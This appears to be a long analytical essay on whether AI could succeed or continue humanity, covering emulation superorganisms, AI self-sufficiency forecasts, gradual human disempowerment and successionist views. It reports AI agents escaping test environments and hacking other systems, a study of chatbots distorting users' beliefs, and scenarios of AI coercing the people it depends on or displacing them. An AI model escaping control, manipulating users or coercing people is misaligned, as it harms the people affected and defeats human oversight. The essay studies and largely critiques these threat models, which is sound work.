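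Competing AI systems might be as divided as human society. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how copies of one mind could avoid such divisions. He considers brain emulations, programs that would mimic a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one, but a technical study he cites suggested it might be feasible by the middle of this century.

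An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply the emulation's output several times, because the copies would always be working at their best. Copies would try to escape if they cared about their own survival, but would accept deletion if they cared only about their group's goals. Groups of willing copies could undercut everyone else in an open market, and would come to make up most of the emulation population.

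Emulations could also stay loyal. Their values might drift with experience, but a group could test one copy thoroughly, use it to staff a whole bureaucracy, and replace each official with a fresh copy before its values changed. In war, a society of such copies could lose nine-tenths of its members and treat the loss as a temporary shortage of hardware. Shulman thinks these groups might form a singleton more easily than people could, whether to keep the peace or to run a permanent tyranny.

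A society of software copies of a human mind, all willing to be deleted, would be a much better superorganism than human society. Heylighen and Campbell traced much of the conflict among people to the fact that they can all reproduce, and the copies would not have this rivalry. The society would be a successor to humanity because it would be made entirely of software, although it would also continue humanity by descent, since its first member would have been copied from a human mind.

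Shulman's argument applies only partly to today's AI. Companies already run many copies of a model and stop each one when its work is done. But when a buyer and a seller both use the same model to haggle over a price, the two copies work against each other because they follow different instructions. Copies of a model don't form a superorganism unless they share aims that outweigh their individual instructions.

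### Whether superhuman intelligence needs a network

Heylighen argued directly against all this in a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that people will probably build AI as intelligent as themselves within centuries. He expected AI more intelligent than any person within decades of that, and later AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Like I. J. Good, he expected each system to design a better one. He allowed that a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop could prevent this.

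In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen argues that intelligence can't develop in a closed system, because it depends on a rich exchange between the senses, the body and the outside world. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by lifting and dropping things. A program that only rewrote itself couldn't tell whether its changes made it better at dealing with anything outside. Heylighen also thinks that it would lack values, which need rich surroundings too, and that its progress would level off as a result.

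He concludes that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a global brain. This conclusion needs another premise, presumably about scale. One body can be in only one place, while billions of people and their instruments are in contact with the world in many places at once. Finding the Higgs boson, for example, took a 27-kilometre collider and thousands of people. If each further advance needs that much contact with the world, no single machine could get far ahead of humanity by thinking alone.

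In *The Singularity*, his reply to Heylighen and other commentators, Chalmers answers that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". An AI could have a robot body and live among other intelligent systems. Developers could also simulate its surroundings, though this would take more computing power. Chalmers gives the same answer about values, since Heylighen's only reason for thinking an AI would lack them was that it would lack rich surroundings.

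A simulation would contain only what its makers already knew or assumed about the world, so it might not reveal that their chemistry was wrong. But an AI could also have cameras, telescopes and a laboratory in which robots mix the chemicals. A company that runs driverless taxis already collects data from its whole fleet and uses it to improve the software in every car. This system is distributed and in constant contact with the world, but the passengers contribute very little to its thinking.

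Heylighen's argument gives a good reason to think that a superintelligence would need contact with the world, but no reason to think this contact must go through people. The need for contact might still make an intelligence explosion slower than Chalmers's argument suggests, because bacteria take time to grow and drug trials take years, however clever the researcher is.

A network could also become generally intelligent with hardly any people in it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. They imagine several AI agents producing a financial report that none of them could write alone. One finds company filings and market news, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. If agents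 shared communication standards, they could buy one another's services, as in Goertzel's marketplace. The market as a whole would then be generally intelligent, and there might be no clear moment when it became so.

Tomašev and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect this: no single model had enough abilities, and specialised agents would be cheaper than one highly capable model for most jobs. The first reason has weakened since they wrote. They reported that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, whereas the best models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. The second reason still holds, because routine jobs such as sorting invoices don't need the most capable model.

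People could be part of the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues describe a version in which the agents set all the objectives and hand narrow or physical tasks to people. This would be a network of people and machines, much as Heylighen predicted, but it would pursue aims that no person had chosen, as proponents of the successor view warned.

### Two kinds of independence

An AI could be independent of people in its aims, in its upkeep, or in both. A house cat has its own aims but relies on its owner for food. The Voyager 1 space probe is closer to the opposite. Nobody has touched it since its launch in 1977, but it has only the purposes its engineers gave it. A complete successor to humanity would need both kinds of independence, and each would have to be shown separately.

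An AI that could do research unaided could also contribute to its own upkeep by helping to develop its successors. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The company's AI, Claude, had helped to find the proof. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

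People contributed less to a set of results that OpenAI published in October. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Retraction Watch reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. The model did this without a body or a laboratory, which is a problem for Heylighen's argument. He could reply that mathematics is an exception, because a computer can often check a proof without observing the world. The model had also learned from centuries of human mathematics. In November, five outside experts accepted another OpenAI proof, about the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force, but said it hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

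Mathematicians often give an AI a question that is already precisely stated, whereas AI researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this kind of judgement by giving eight open-ended AI research tasks to 24 experts and to the model Claude Opus 5.5. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding program ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. This makes it harder to argue that AI will always need people for research judgement, although people still chose the eight tasks.

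AI's work inside an AI company looks less independent. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI made 91.3 per cent of the code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of the packages of changes that engineers submitted had involved fewer than three human instructions. The 88 per cent figure refers to the remaining packages.

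The remaining 88 per cent would therefore include both a change that took three short instructions and one whose core an engineer rewrote by hand. The figure shows how often people took part, but not how much they contributed or whether the AI would have failed without them. People may also have taken part in the other 12 per cent, since up to two instructions were allowed.

DeepMind also reported that AI hadn't significantly sped up its progress. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if improvements are getting harder to find and AI's help is keeping the pace steady. Executives also have an interest in making their products sound powerful.

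None of this is much evidence about an AI's aims, since an AI could do all of DeepMind's research and still want only to carry out its instructions. Cases where AI agents have acted outside the bounds people set are more relevant. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

These cases show that an agent's conduct can escape control. They are weaker evidence that the agent had a final goal of its own, because an agent may break a rule to finish a task that somebody gave it. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect such behavior, which could be dangerous even if every task came from a person. These agents also depended on people to build and power the computers they ran on, as other software does.

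### Mines, power stations and hands

An AI that could do all its own research would still need electricity. Data centres and power grids depend on constant work by electricians, utility crews and other technicians (Fortune column, 2026). Chips wear out or become obsolete, and making new ones takes specialised factories, which need machines, chemicals and ultimately mines.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a test of whether AI can maintain itself without humans. An AI population would be self-sufficient if it could survive and grow after every human had died. Cotra, who works at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, considers this plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not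 within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks robots' main limitation is poor control software, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also a problem, because no robot hand is as sensitive as a human one. He also thinks a robot that goes back to the factory every week is a poor substitute for a person who can work for decades. He mentions a company whose delivery robots seemed to work well when he visited six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

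Lee also raises the problem of knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production can't keep up with demand. An AI good enough at learning by trial and error might also rediscover this knowledge.

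Both sides can point to past automation. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI supply chain depends on 50 million people and automation removes 99 per cent of their work. The supply chain would then need 500,000 people, but if it also grew a hundredfold, it would need 50 million again. AI can therefore depend on people for a long time even if they do only a small share of the work, unless that share falls to zero.

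Cotra guesses that it would now take tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population, and Lee agrees. Nobody has done a detailed count, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. If the number is even roughly in the millions, AI could not yet be a complete successor to humanity. An AI that killed everyone now would soon die too, just as the contagious tumour that lives on dogs would die if it killed every dog.

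People could lose control over what they do even while AI depends on their work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that rapid industrial growth will begin with human workers directed by AI, with fully automated robot factories coming later. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and obeyed instructions from an earpiece, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra worries about the point at which AI needs only a few thousand people, because it could then rely on those who were willing and coerce the rest.

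## What happens to people inside the larger system

Being part of a larger system wouldn't guarantee people good treatment. The system might exist for their benefit, use them as a body uses its cells, or carry on after it has stopped needing them. So the continuation view isn't necessarily kinder than Cotra's picture of an AI coercing the few people it still needs, though it sounds kinder because it includes people in the system.

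### A society with no feelings of its own

Spencer gave the answer most favorable to individuals in *The Social Organism* (1860), which compares societies with animals. Both grow and become more complex, their parts come to depend on one another, and both outlive their parts. But in an animal only the nervous tissue feels, so Spencer thought the rest of the body should serve it. In a society every member feels, and the whole has no "corporate consciousness" that could be happy or miserable. He concluded that the state exists solely for its citizens' benefit, so nobody may sacrifice them to its supposed good.

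Spencer's argument is about what is right, and it doesn't protect anyone by itself. In the year he published it, the United States held nearly four million people in slavery. Other people were using them as parts, which didn't require the country to have a mind of its own.

If the larger system did acquire a mind but couldn't feel, Spencer's argument would still hold, however well the system planned, because only people could suffer. If the system could feel, as Schwitzgebel thinks a country might, that part of the argument would fail, but people would still have feelings of their own after joining it. Both the system and its members would then have a welfare, whereas an animal's cells presumably have none to weigh against the animal's.

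Spencer makes it harder to decide whose welfare should come first, because he believed that labourers felt less than cultivated people did. By that reasoning, a mind far more sensitive than any human might matter more than all of humanity. His conclusion that a society's members shouldn't be sacrificed to it is less vulnerable to this objection if each person's welfare limits what others may do to that person, however much they would gain. Spencer seems to have believed in such a limit, since he called the members' feelings an "everlasting reason" against sacrificing them, but he doesn't argue for it.

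Heylighen similarly argues from efficiency that a superorganism would do best if its members decided things for themselves. He relies on a law of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, that a system needs at least as many kinds of response as it has kinds of trouble to counter. A superorganism in which everybody thought alike would therefore be inefficient. Even an ant colony finds more food if some ants wander off the trail. A more integrated society also offers people more kinds of work, lets them travel and speak more easily, and has less need to watch them.

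He expects the new constraints to fall mainly on dictators and robber barons, because organisations that depend on one another are less able to dominate. He compares the constraints on everyone else to traffic rules. Having to drive on one side of the road takes away a freedom hardly anyone wants and makes it possible to drive across a continent.

Heylighen was extrapolating from trends that looked better in 2007 than they do now. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, reported declines in global freedom for nineteen years in a row up to 2024. Ashby's law also supports a weaker conclusion than his. An army may let a junior officer choose how to take a hill but not whether to fight the war. And the law requires variety, but not specifically human variety, so a system that got enough from AI agents would not need it from people.

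People could refuse to join, and Heylighen thinks the system would tolerate hermits and monasteries as long as they did no harm. He expects few to leave, because they would give up comfort, company and medicine. Countries that cut themselves off, such as communist Albania, fell behind. People who wanted to stay could also find that they had nothing left to offer.

### Hair, nails and the appendix

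Britton, whose play put the world's brain in the Sahara, was delighted by the idea of people losing their autonomy to it. He had started factory work at thirteen, according to Moynihan, and had Stalinist sympathies. Someone who has taken orders in a factory since he was a boy may think he has little autonomy to lose, and may prefer orders that at least serve everyone.

Russell's retort about hair and nails implied that a body is a bad model for a just society, and he added that nobody respects an inflamed appendix's right to self-determination. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley had made much the same objection to his friend Spencer in 1871, arguing that if society resembled a body, it would need a government as commanding as the brain. Spencer's case for liberty depends on a difference he sees between societies and bodies, so anyone who insists that society is an organism in every respect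 can't use it.

Wheeler noted that worker ants had lost the wings and fertility of their solitary ancestors, along with some of their brain, and he shuddered at the idea of humanity going the same way. The novelist Paul Gurk, writing in Nazi Berlin in the 1930s, imagined a "grey humanity" that had merged into one vast machine. It levelled the mountains because it found unevenness ugly, and its final goal was the "procreation of machines by machines".

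Yet even Rainey's comparison of people to mitochondria allows that a subordinate part has some protection. A body has to supply its working muscles with blood, or it can't move. This protection lasts only as long as the muscles are working, so a leg in plaster starts to waste within weeks. Russell's appendix has less protection than a muscle, because a surgeon can remove it and the patient can go home a day or two later.

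### What institutions needed people for

Kulveit and colleagues think that people's safety has depended largely on their being useful in this way. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but institutions have also served people because they couldn't function without them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state run without people.

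In the economy, work and spending support each other. Consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay about 60 per cent. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI did her work more cheaply, she would lose her pay and could no longer buy the coffee. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to others, but AI might take over those too.

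Some of this could begin before AI can do the work. If people expect AI to do translation in five years, students have little reason to train as translators, and agencies have little reason to train them. There will then be fewer good translators, which is one more reason to use AI. Wages could be misleading in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues have a simple model of this in which wages rise while people are needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last of them.

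The state needs taxes, officials and soldiers. It has also needed educated workers and willing recruits, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments educated their people and the countries became democracies within about two generations. Even a tyrant depends on guards, who might refuse an order. In Leipzig in 1989, troops let the marchers pass, but armed robots would have done this only if someone had designed them to let marchers through.

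Culture depends on people to hold its ideas. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. An idea that is bad for its followers' survival usually disappears with them. But if AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to most of what was published, an idea could spread among those systems regardless of its effect on people.

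Kulveit and colleagues see a small sign of this in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But it was mostly people who spread Sydney, because they found it funny or alarming, so the example is stronger evidence that machines can easily retain an idea than that they pass ideas on by themselves.

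Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. A company that has replaced its staff can spend some of the savings on lobbying against limits on AI. A government that relies on the company's taxes will be inclined to listen, and voters who get their news from AI may hear little about the alternatives. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public opinion. That example is hopeful, though, because smoking fell from about 42 per cent of American adults in 1965 to about 11 per cent by 2023. It fell because doctors, lawyers and officials fought back, which they could do because they already held positions inside the institutions that mattered.

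### A state that lives on AI firms

Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year. At first nearly all the money comes from taxes on people's wages and shopping, but a generation later nearly all of it comes from a few AI firms. In both periods the finance ministry considers closing the universities, which would save $5 billion a year but eventually reduce people's earnings, and the taxes they pay, by a tenth.

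| $ billion a year | Funded by workers | Funded by AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from people | 90 | 10 |
| Taxes from AI firms | 10 | 90 |
| Saved by closing the universities | 5 | 5 |
| Lost in taxes from people | 9 | 1 |
| Effect on the budget | −4 | +4 |

The first government loses money by neglecting its people and the second profits from it, even if the ministers are equally kind. If the AI firms threatened to move a tenth of their business abroad, the first government would stand to lose $1 billion and the second $9 billion. A general strike, however, would worry the second government much less.

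The second government could give everyone a generous allowance from taxes on the AI firms, and most people might be richer than before. But they would now depend on a state that hardly needed them. It could reduce the allowance, or withhold it from people who caused trouble. Kulveit and colleagues call using the state to repair the economy "shifting the burden", because it makes people rely more on the state just as they are losing influence over it.

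Oil states are a partial test of how people might fare in a state funded by AI. Saudi and Omani citizens are mostly comfortable by world standards, but they can't vote their rulers out. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, compares the future AI-funded state to Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, but says most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. The situation of Saudi and Omani citizens is a better warning than poverty would be, because it shows that people can be well provided for and still have little say.

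Norway also has enormous oil revenues, but its voters still choose the government. It was a democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still needs its workers. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied two centuries of data on countries and found in 2011 that oil and minerals don't generally make a country less democratic. So a government with the budget in the table would be tempted to ignore its citizens, but institutions that people built earlier may be strong enough to stop it. No oil state has yet been able to replace its police and civil service with machines as well, so we don't know whether those institutions would hold if one could.

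### Companies that trade with each other

The table assumes that the AI firms still sell to people. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes how they might stop needing human customers. Companies automate because it makes them faster, and automated companies prefer to deal with one another for the same reason. A builder whose AI needs to order cement tonight will buy from a supplier whose AI answers in a second rather than one whose manager is back on Monday.

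In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes a "production web" in which automated mines, builders, factories and power companies supply one another until they need nothing from outside. They then have no commercial reason to look after people. In his story, they attack no one, but they gradually use up or spoil things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch put the chance of human extinction through this sort of handover at about 50 per cent, with most of the risk falling between 2030 and 2040. That estimate is his own judgement and isn't derived from the story.

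Critics of the story asked why a company would go on expanding if its AI manager wanted what the shareholders wanted. Shareholders need to breathe, they argued, so a loyal manager would warn them and work to protect the air. Critch answers that the AI can be loyal and still do the damage. At first it checks its decisions with the board. The board then finds that rivals who skip these meetings move faster, and it tells the AI to check less often, even though the AI warns of the risk. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but none will slow down alone.

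Critch describes a failure to reach an agreement, but people sometimes reach one. German law keeps most shops closed on Sundays. A shop that closed by itself might lose customers to the one next door, but no shop loses much when they all close. The law works because a shopper in Cologne can't easily go to another country for a pair of shoes. An agreement among AI companies would have to cover most of the world, though loyal AI might help negotiate it and catch anyone who cheated.

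### Customers, owners and voters

Companies make what their customers pay for, so human demand guarantees human influence only while people do most of the spending. In an invented example, people account for 95 per cent of spending, and automated companies buying for their own expansion account for the other 5 per cent. If people's spending grows by 2 per cent a year and the companies' by 20 per cent, after 30 years people spend 81 per cent more than they did at the start, but their share of the total has fallen to 13 per cent.

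Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and music reach more people than ever but who have little influence over the countries they live in. The disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities, for example because companies outbid them for land and electricity. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes straight from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It leaves out the savings, unemployment pay and voter anger that would normally come in between.

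Statistics don't yet show AI displacing people from the economy. Labour's share of American business output fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began keeping records in 1947. But most of the fall came in the 2000s, long before chatbots were widely used. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, which would be a better test of whether AI is displacing people.

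Owners could keep control even if workers lost it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company that an AI would run and people would own. In reply to the objection that such companies would speed up human disempowerment, it argues that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway, and that owners won't be inclined to let the AI spend the company's money on its own whims. But owners can stop such spending only if they notice it. Most people would also have little of this control, since even in the United States the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of all shares.

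Ownership can also stop giving people power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats had a huge head start in the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of their descendants are rich today, so ownership protected their comfort much better than their power. The aristocrats were also competing with people, who needed somewhere to live, as a superintelligence would not.

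Voting may protect people more than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Pensioners do little paid work and few could serve in an army, yet governments in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. If usefulness were people's only protection, pensioners would be among the first to suffer. But younger people pay for those pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and AI firms don't have that reason to be generous.

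*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone objects, which would be unusual. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour can start a run on a sound bank, and fear of AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before AI had displaced many workers. The American votes against data centres look like an early case. The paper claims only that resistance would make the future much less smooth, not that it would succeed.

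People would have to resist while resistance could still work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people's influence as a quantity between 0 and 1, and separately estimates how likely they are to lose it for good. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, though they might still hold elections. Under this definition, voters are not permanently disempowered if they could still throw out a system in which AI writes most of the laws. Even people whose votes change nothing are not permanently disempowered if they could regain their influence in some other way, as East Germans did by marching in 1989. However, there is no agreed way to measure influence on this scale, and different people would count different kinds of influence.

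AI might also help protect people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests as fast as other machines argue against them. But people may prefer an AI that weakens them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. A company competing for users' approval would have a reason to offer more of them.

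The same study predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. A newspaper columnist who lets AI write the column may publish three times as much as one who doesn't, and drive the other out of business. If the AI's opinions gradually replace the columnist's, human opinion will have lost influence even though a human still has the job.

### A society of messages

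Global-brain theorists expect people to do well because people were here first and so can keep the technologies that suit them and discard the rest. *Creatures of the semiosphere* (Lenartowicz, 2017) objects that people aren't the only ones choosing. It argues that social systems, which began to emerge as early as the Neolithic, can become intelligent agents in their own right, perhaps more advanced than any individual. They would be a third party, alongside humans and machines, and would exert their own selection pressure. A hospital, for example, may choose record-keeping software because it bills insurers correctly, even though the doctors and nurses hate using it.

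This argument builds on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a society consists of communications, not people. *Social systems*, a related paper, applies the idea to NASA. When Alan Shepard reported "A-OK full go" at his launch in 1961, the phrase became part of NASA, as did everyone's understanding of it, but his unspoken thoughts remained outside. NASA persists because new messages refer to old ones, and its staff don't have to agree about them. One NASA scientist explained that the agency had changed its motto to "For the benefit of all" after complaints about the word "mankind", while a flight controller couldn't recall it having one.

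In *Niklas Luhmann's Social Systems*, Lenartowicz describes people as "merely environmental resources" for social systems. Human minds have usually decided what to say and how to understand it, but *Social systems* allows that something else could do so. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that because Luhmann separated communication from consciousness, his theory lets a language model take part in communication without anyone having to show that it thinks or feels. Lenartowicz warns that new technology could free social systems as well as people, and social systems would then presumably no longer depend on us.

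A society could still need people even if they are part of its environment, just as a fish needs water. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether states and companies could run on machines alone, and Luhmann's definition can't settle that practical question. But the definition does show that if machines could send and answer the messages, replacing people need not interrupt the system.

Spencer pointed out that a society outlives its members because new ones keep replacing the old, as new cells do in a body. Until now the new members have been people, so the survival of society and of humanity have looked like the same thing. If the new members were machines, society could go on without humanity.

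## Whether a machine heir would carry humanity on

Some people see a society of machines as humanity's heir, and would regard a world without people as a continuation of human history rather than its end. Not all AI successionists argue this way. Some welcome AI because it would come from us, but others welcome it because they think it would be better than us, a reason that would apply equally if the AI came from another star.

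### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the argument from ancestry its best-known name in his book *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit genes from their parents and culture from everybody, and culture has come to matter more and more. Moravec expected machines to carry on the culture without the genes. He compared this to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were clay crystals that copied themselves. The crystals used carbon-based molecules until those molecules could copy themselves without the clay. The prospect didn't alarm Moravec, who thought of the machines as "ourselves in more potent form", a description Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025).

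If the clay theory is right, every living thing owes its existence to clay, yet nobody thinks that clay lives on in a blackbird. The molecules that replaced the clay kept nothing of it. A machine might keep much more of us, but coming from us doesn't guarantee that it will.

The economist Robin Hanson also describes AIs as humanity's descendants, and he thinks that much of the fear of them is fear of the future in general. People in 1500 would have been appalled by much of what their descendants believe. Anyone who insists that the future must keep today's values should therefore worry about human grandchildren too.

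Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation keeps 90 per cent of its parents' values. After seven generations, or about 190 years, slightly less than half of the original values would remain. An AI that kept half of our values would then be about as foreign to us as the people of the early 2200s, and Hanson would have a good case for treating the two alike. An AI that kept none would be further from us than any number of human generations could take us at that rate. Human values also change among people who live together, so parents can argue with their children and sometimes persuade them.

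Language models have given the argument from ancestry a new basis, because they learn from human writing. Arena's *The Silicon Man* argues that a superintelligence built this way would not be an alien mind, since it would have learned from writing of all kinds, from textbooks to careless tweets. But the essay adds that this assumes training methods won't change too much, and they may. Sutton (2026) predicted in a February talk, *The future of AI*, that AI will learn mainly from its own experience instead of human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this on a small scale in 2017, when it mastered chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. A superintelligence that learned in the same way might inherit little from humanity, even though people created it.

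### The universe's next stage

Richard Sutton, who made that prediction, won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, and is the most prominent scientist to argue that succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that power will pass to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced.

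Patel accepted all this, but parts of it are doubtful. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that humanity can stop one particular thing without a unified point of view. The cleverest people in a country don't usually run it, either. Sutton can point to chimpanzees, which now survive only where people let them, but the gap between people and chimpanzees is far wider than that between a physicist and a prime minister.

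Succession wouldn't be good just because it was inevitable, and Sutton allows that it could go badly. He encourages people to be proud of it because of its place in the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have children. Now, Sutton says, people are starting to design intelligent things they do understand, and these will design others.

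That description gives today's developers too much credit, since they train models without fully understanding the result. The larger problem is that a later stage isn't better just because it comes later. For example, physicists expect the last stars to burn out in roughly 100 trillion years, but nobody feels obliged to make that happen sooner.

Sutton thinks it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that the Nazis were human, and that we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Adoption shows that people can choose their relatives, but adopting a child doesn't normally require the parents to die. So even if the choice is ours, choosing to see AIs as kin wouldn't settle whether to step aside for them.

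### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". This doesn't require the successor to be humanity's kin. The definition comes from a *Wired* report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, on a symposium Faggella held in San Francisco in 2025. About 100 people attended, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025).

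The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a second symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences that September, and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it further. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave, since most people in the room disagreed.

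Over drinks after the event, which was about worthiness, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, although only some of them would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if nobody did, because AI had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. His argument was about AI's ancestry, which doesn't establish its worthiness. An AI descended from human culture could be cruel, and a wise one could come from a planet that people have never heard of.

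Samuel reports that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, as Carson's presence shows. Faggella's podcast guests also differ about what should come next. In Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees describes humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. In Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI, which is much closer to what Carson wanted.

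Samuel's own answer to Faggella is that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to anyone who claims to speak for the cosmos, but it would be less effective against a conscious AI, which could say the same about itself.

### The bootloader

Elon Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has no further function. In 2014 he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly looked as if they were. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

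The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace people with machines. It doesn't quite say so, and Musk still warns about AI's dangers, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026). A bootloader also normally stays on the computer and runs again at the next start. But the bootloader is an even worse image of continuation than clay, because an operating system isn't descended from its bootloader and inherits nothing from it.

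Arena offers a kinder comparison, with immigrants who left their old cultures behind at Ellis Island to give their children a better life. Most of them lived to see those children grow up. The essay also describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people learn that aliens bred them for food. They would know what humanity was for, but that would not console them. Likewise, if humanity succeeds as a bootloader, it serves someone else's purpose, unless people have made that purpose their own.

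### What Parfit thought mattered

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked a similar question about individuals in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a different body. Two people wake up, both with his character, his plans and what seem to be memories of his life. They can't both be Parfit, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be him. Strictly speaking, Parfit has not survived. Yet if only one transplant had succeeded, most people would say he had survived, and it seems absurd that two successes should be as bad as death.

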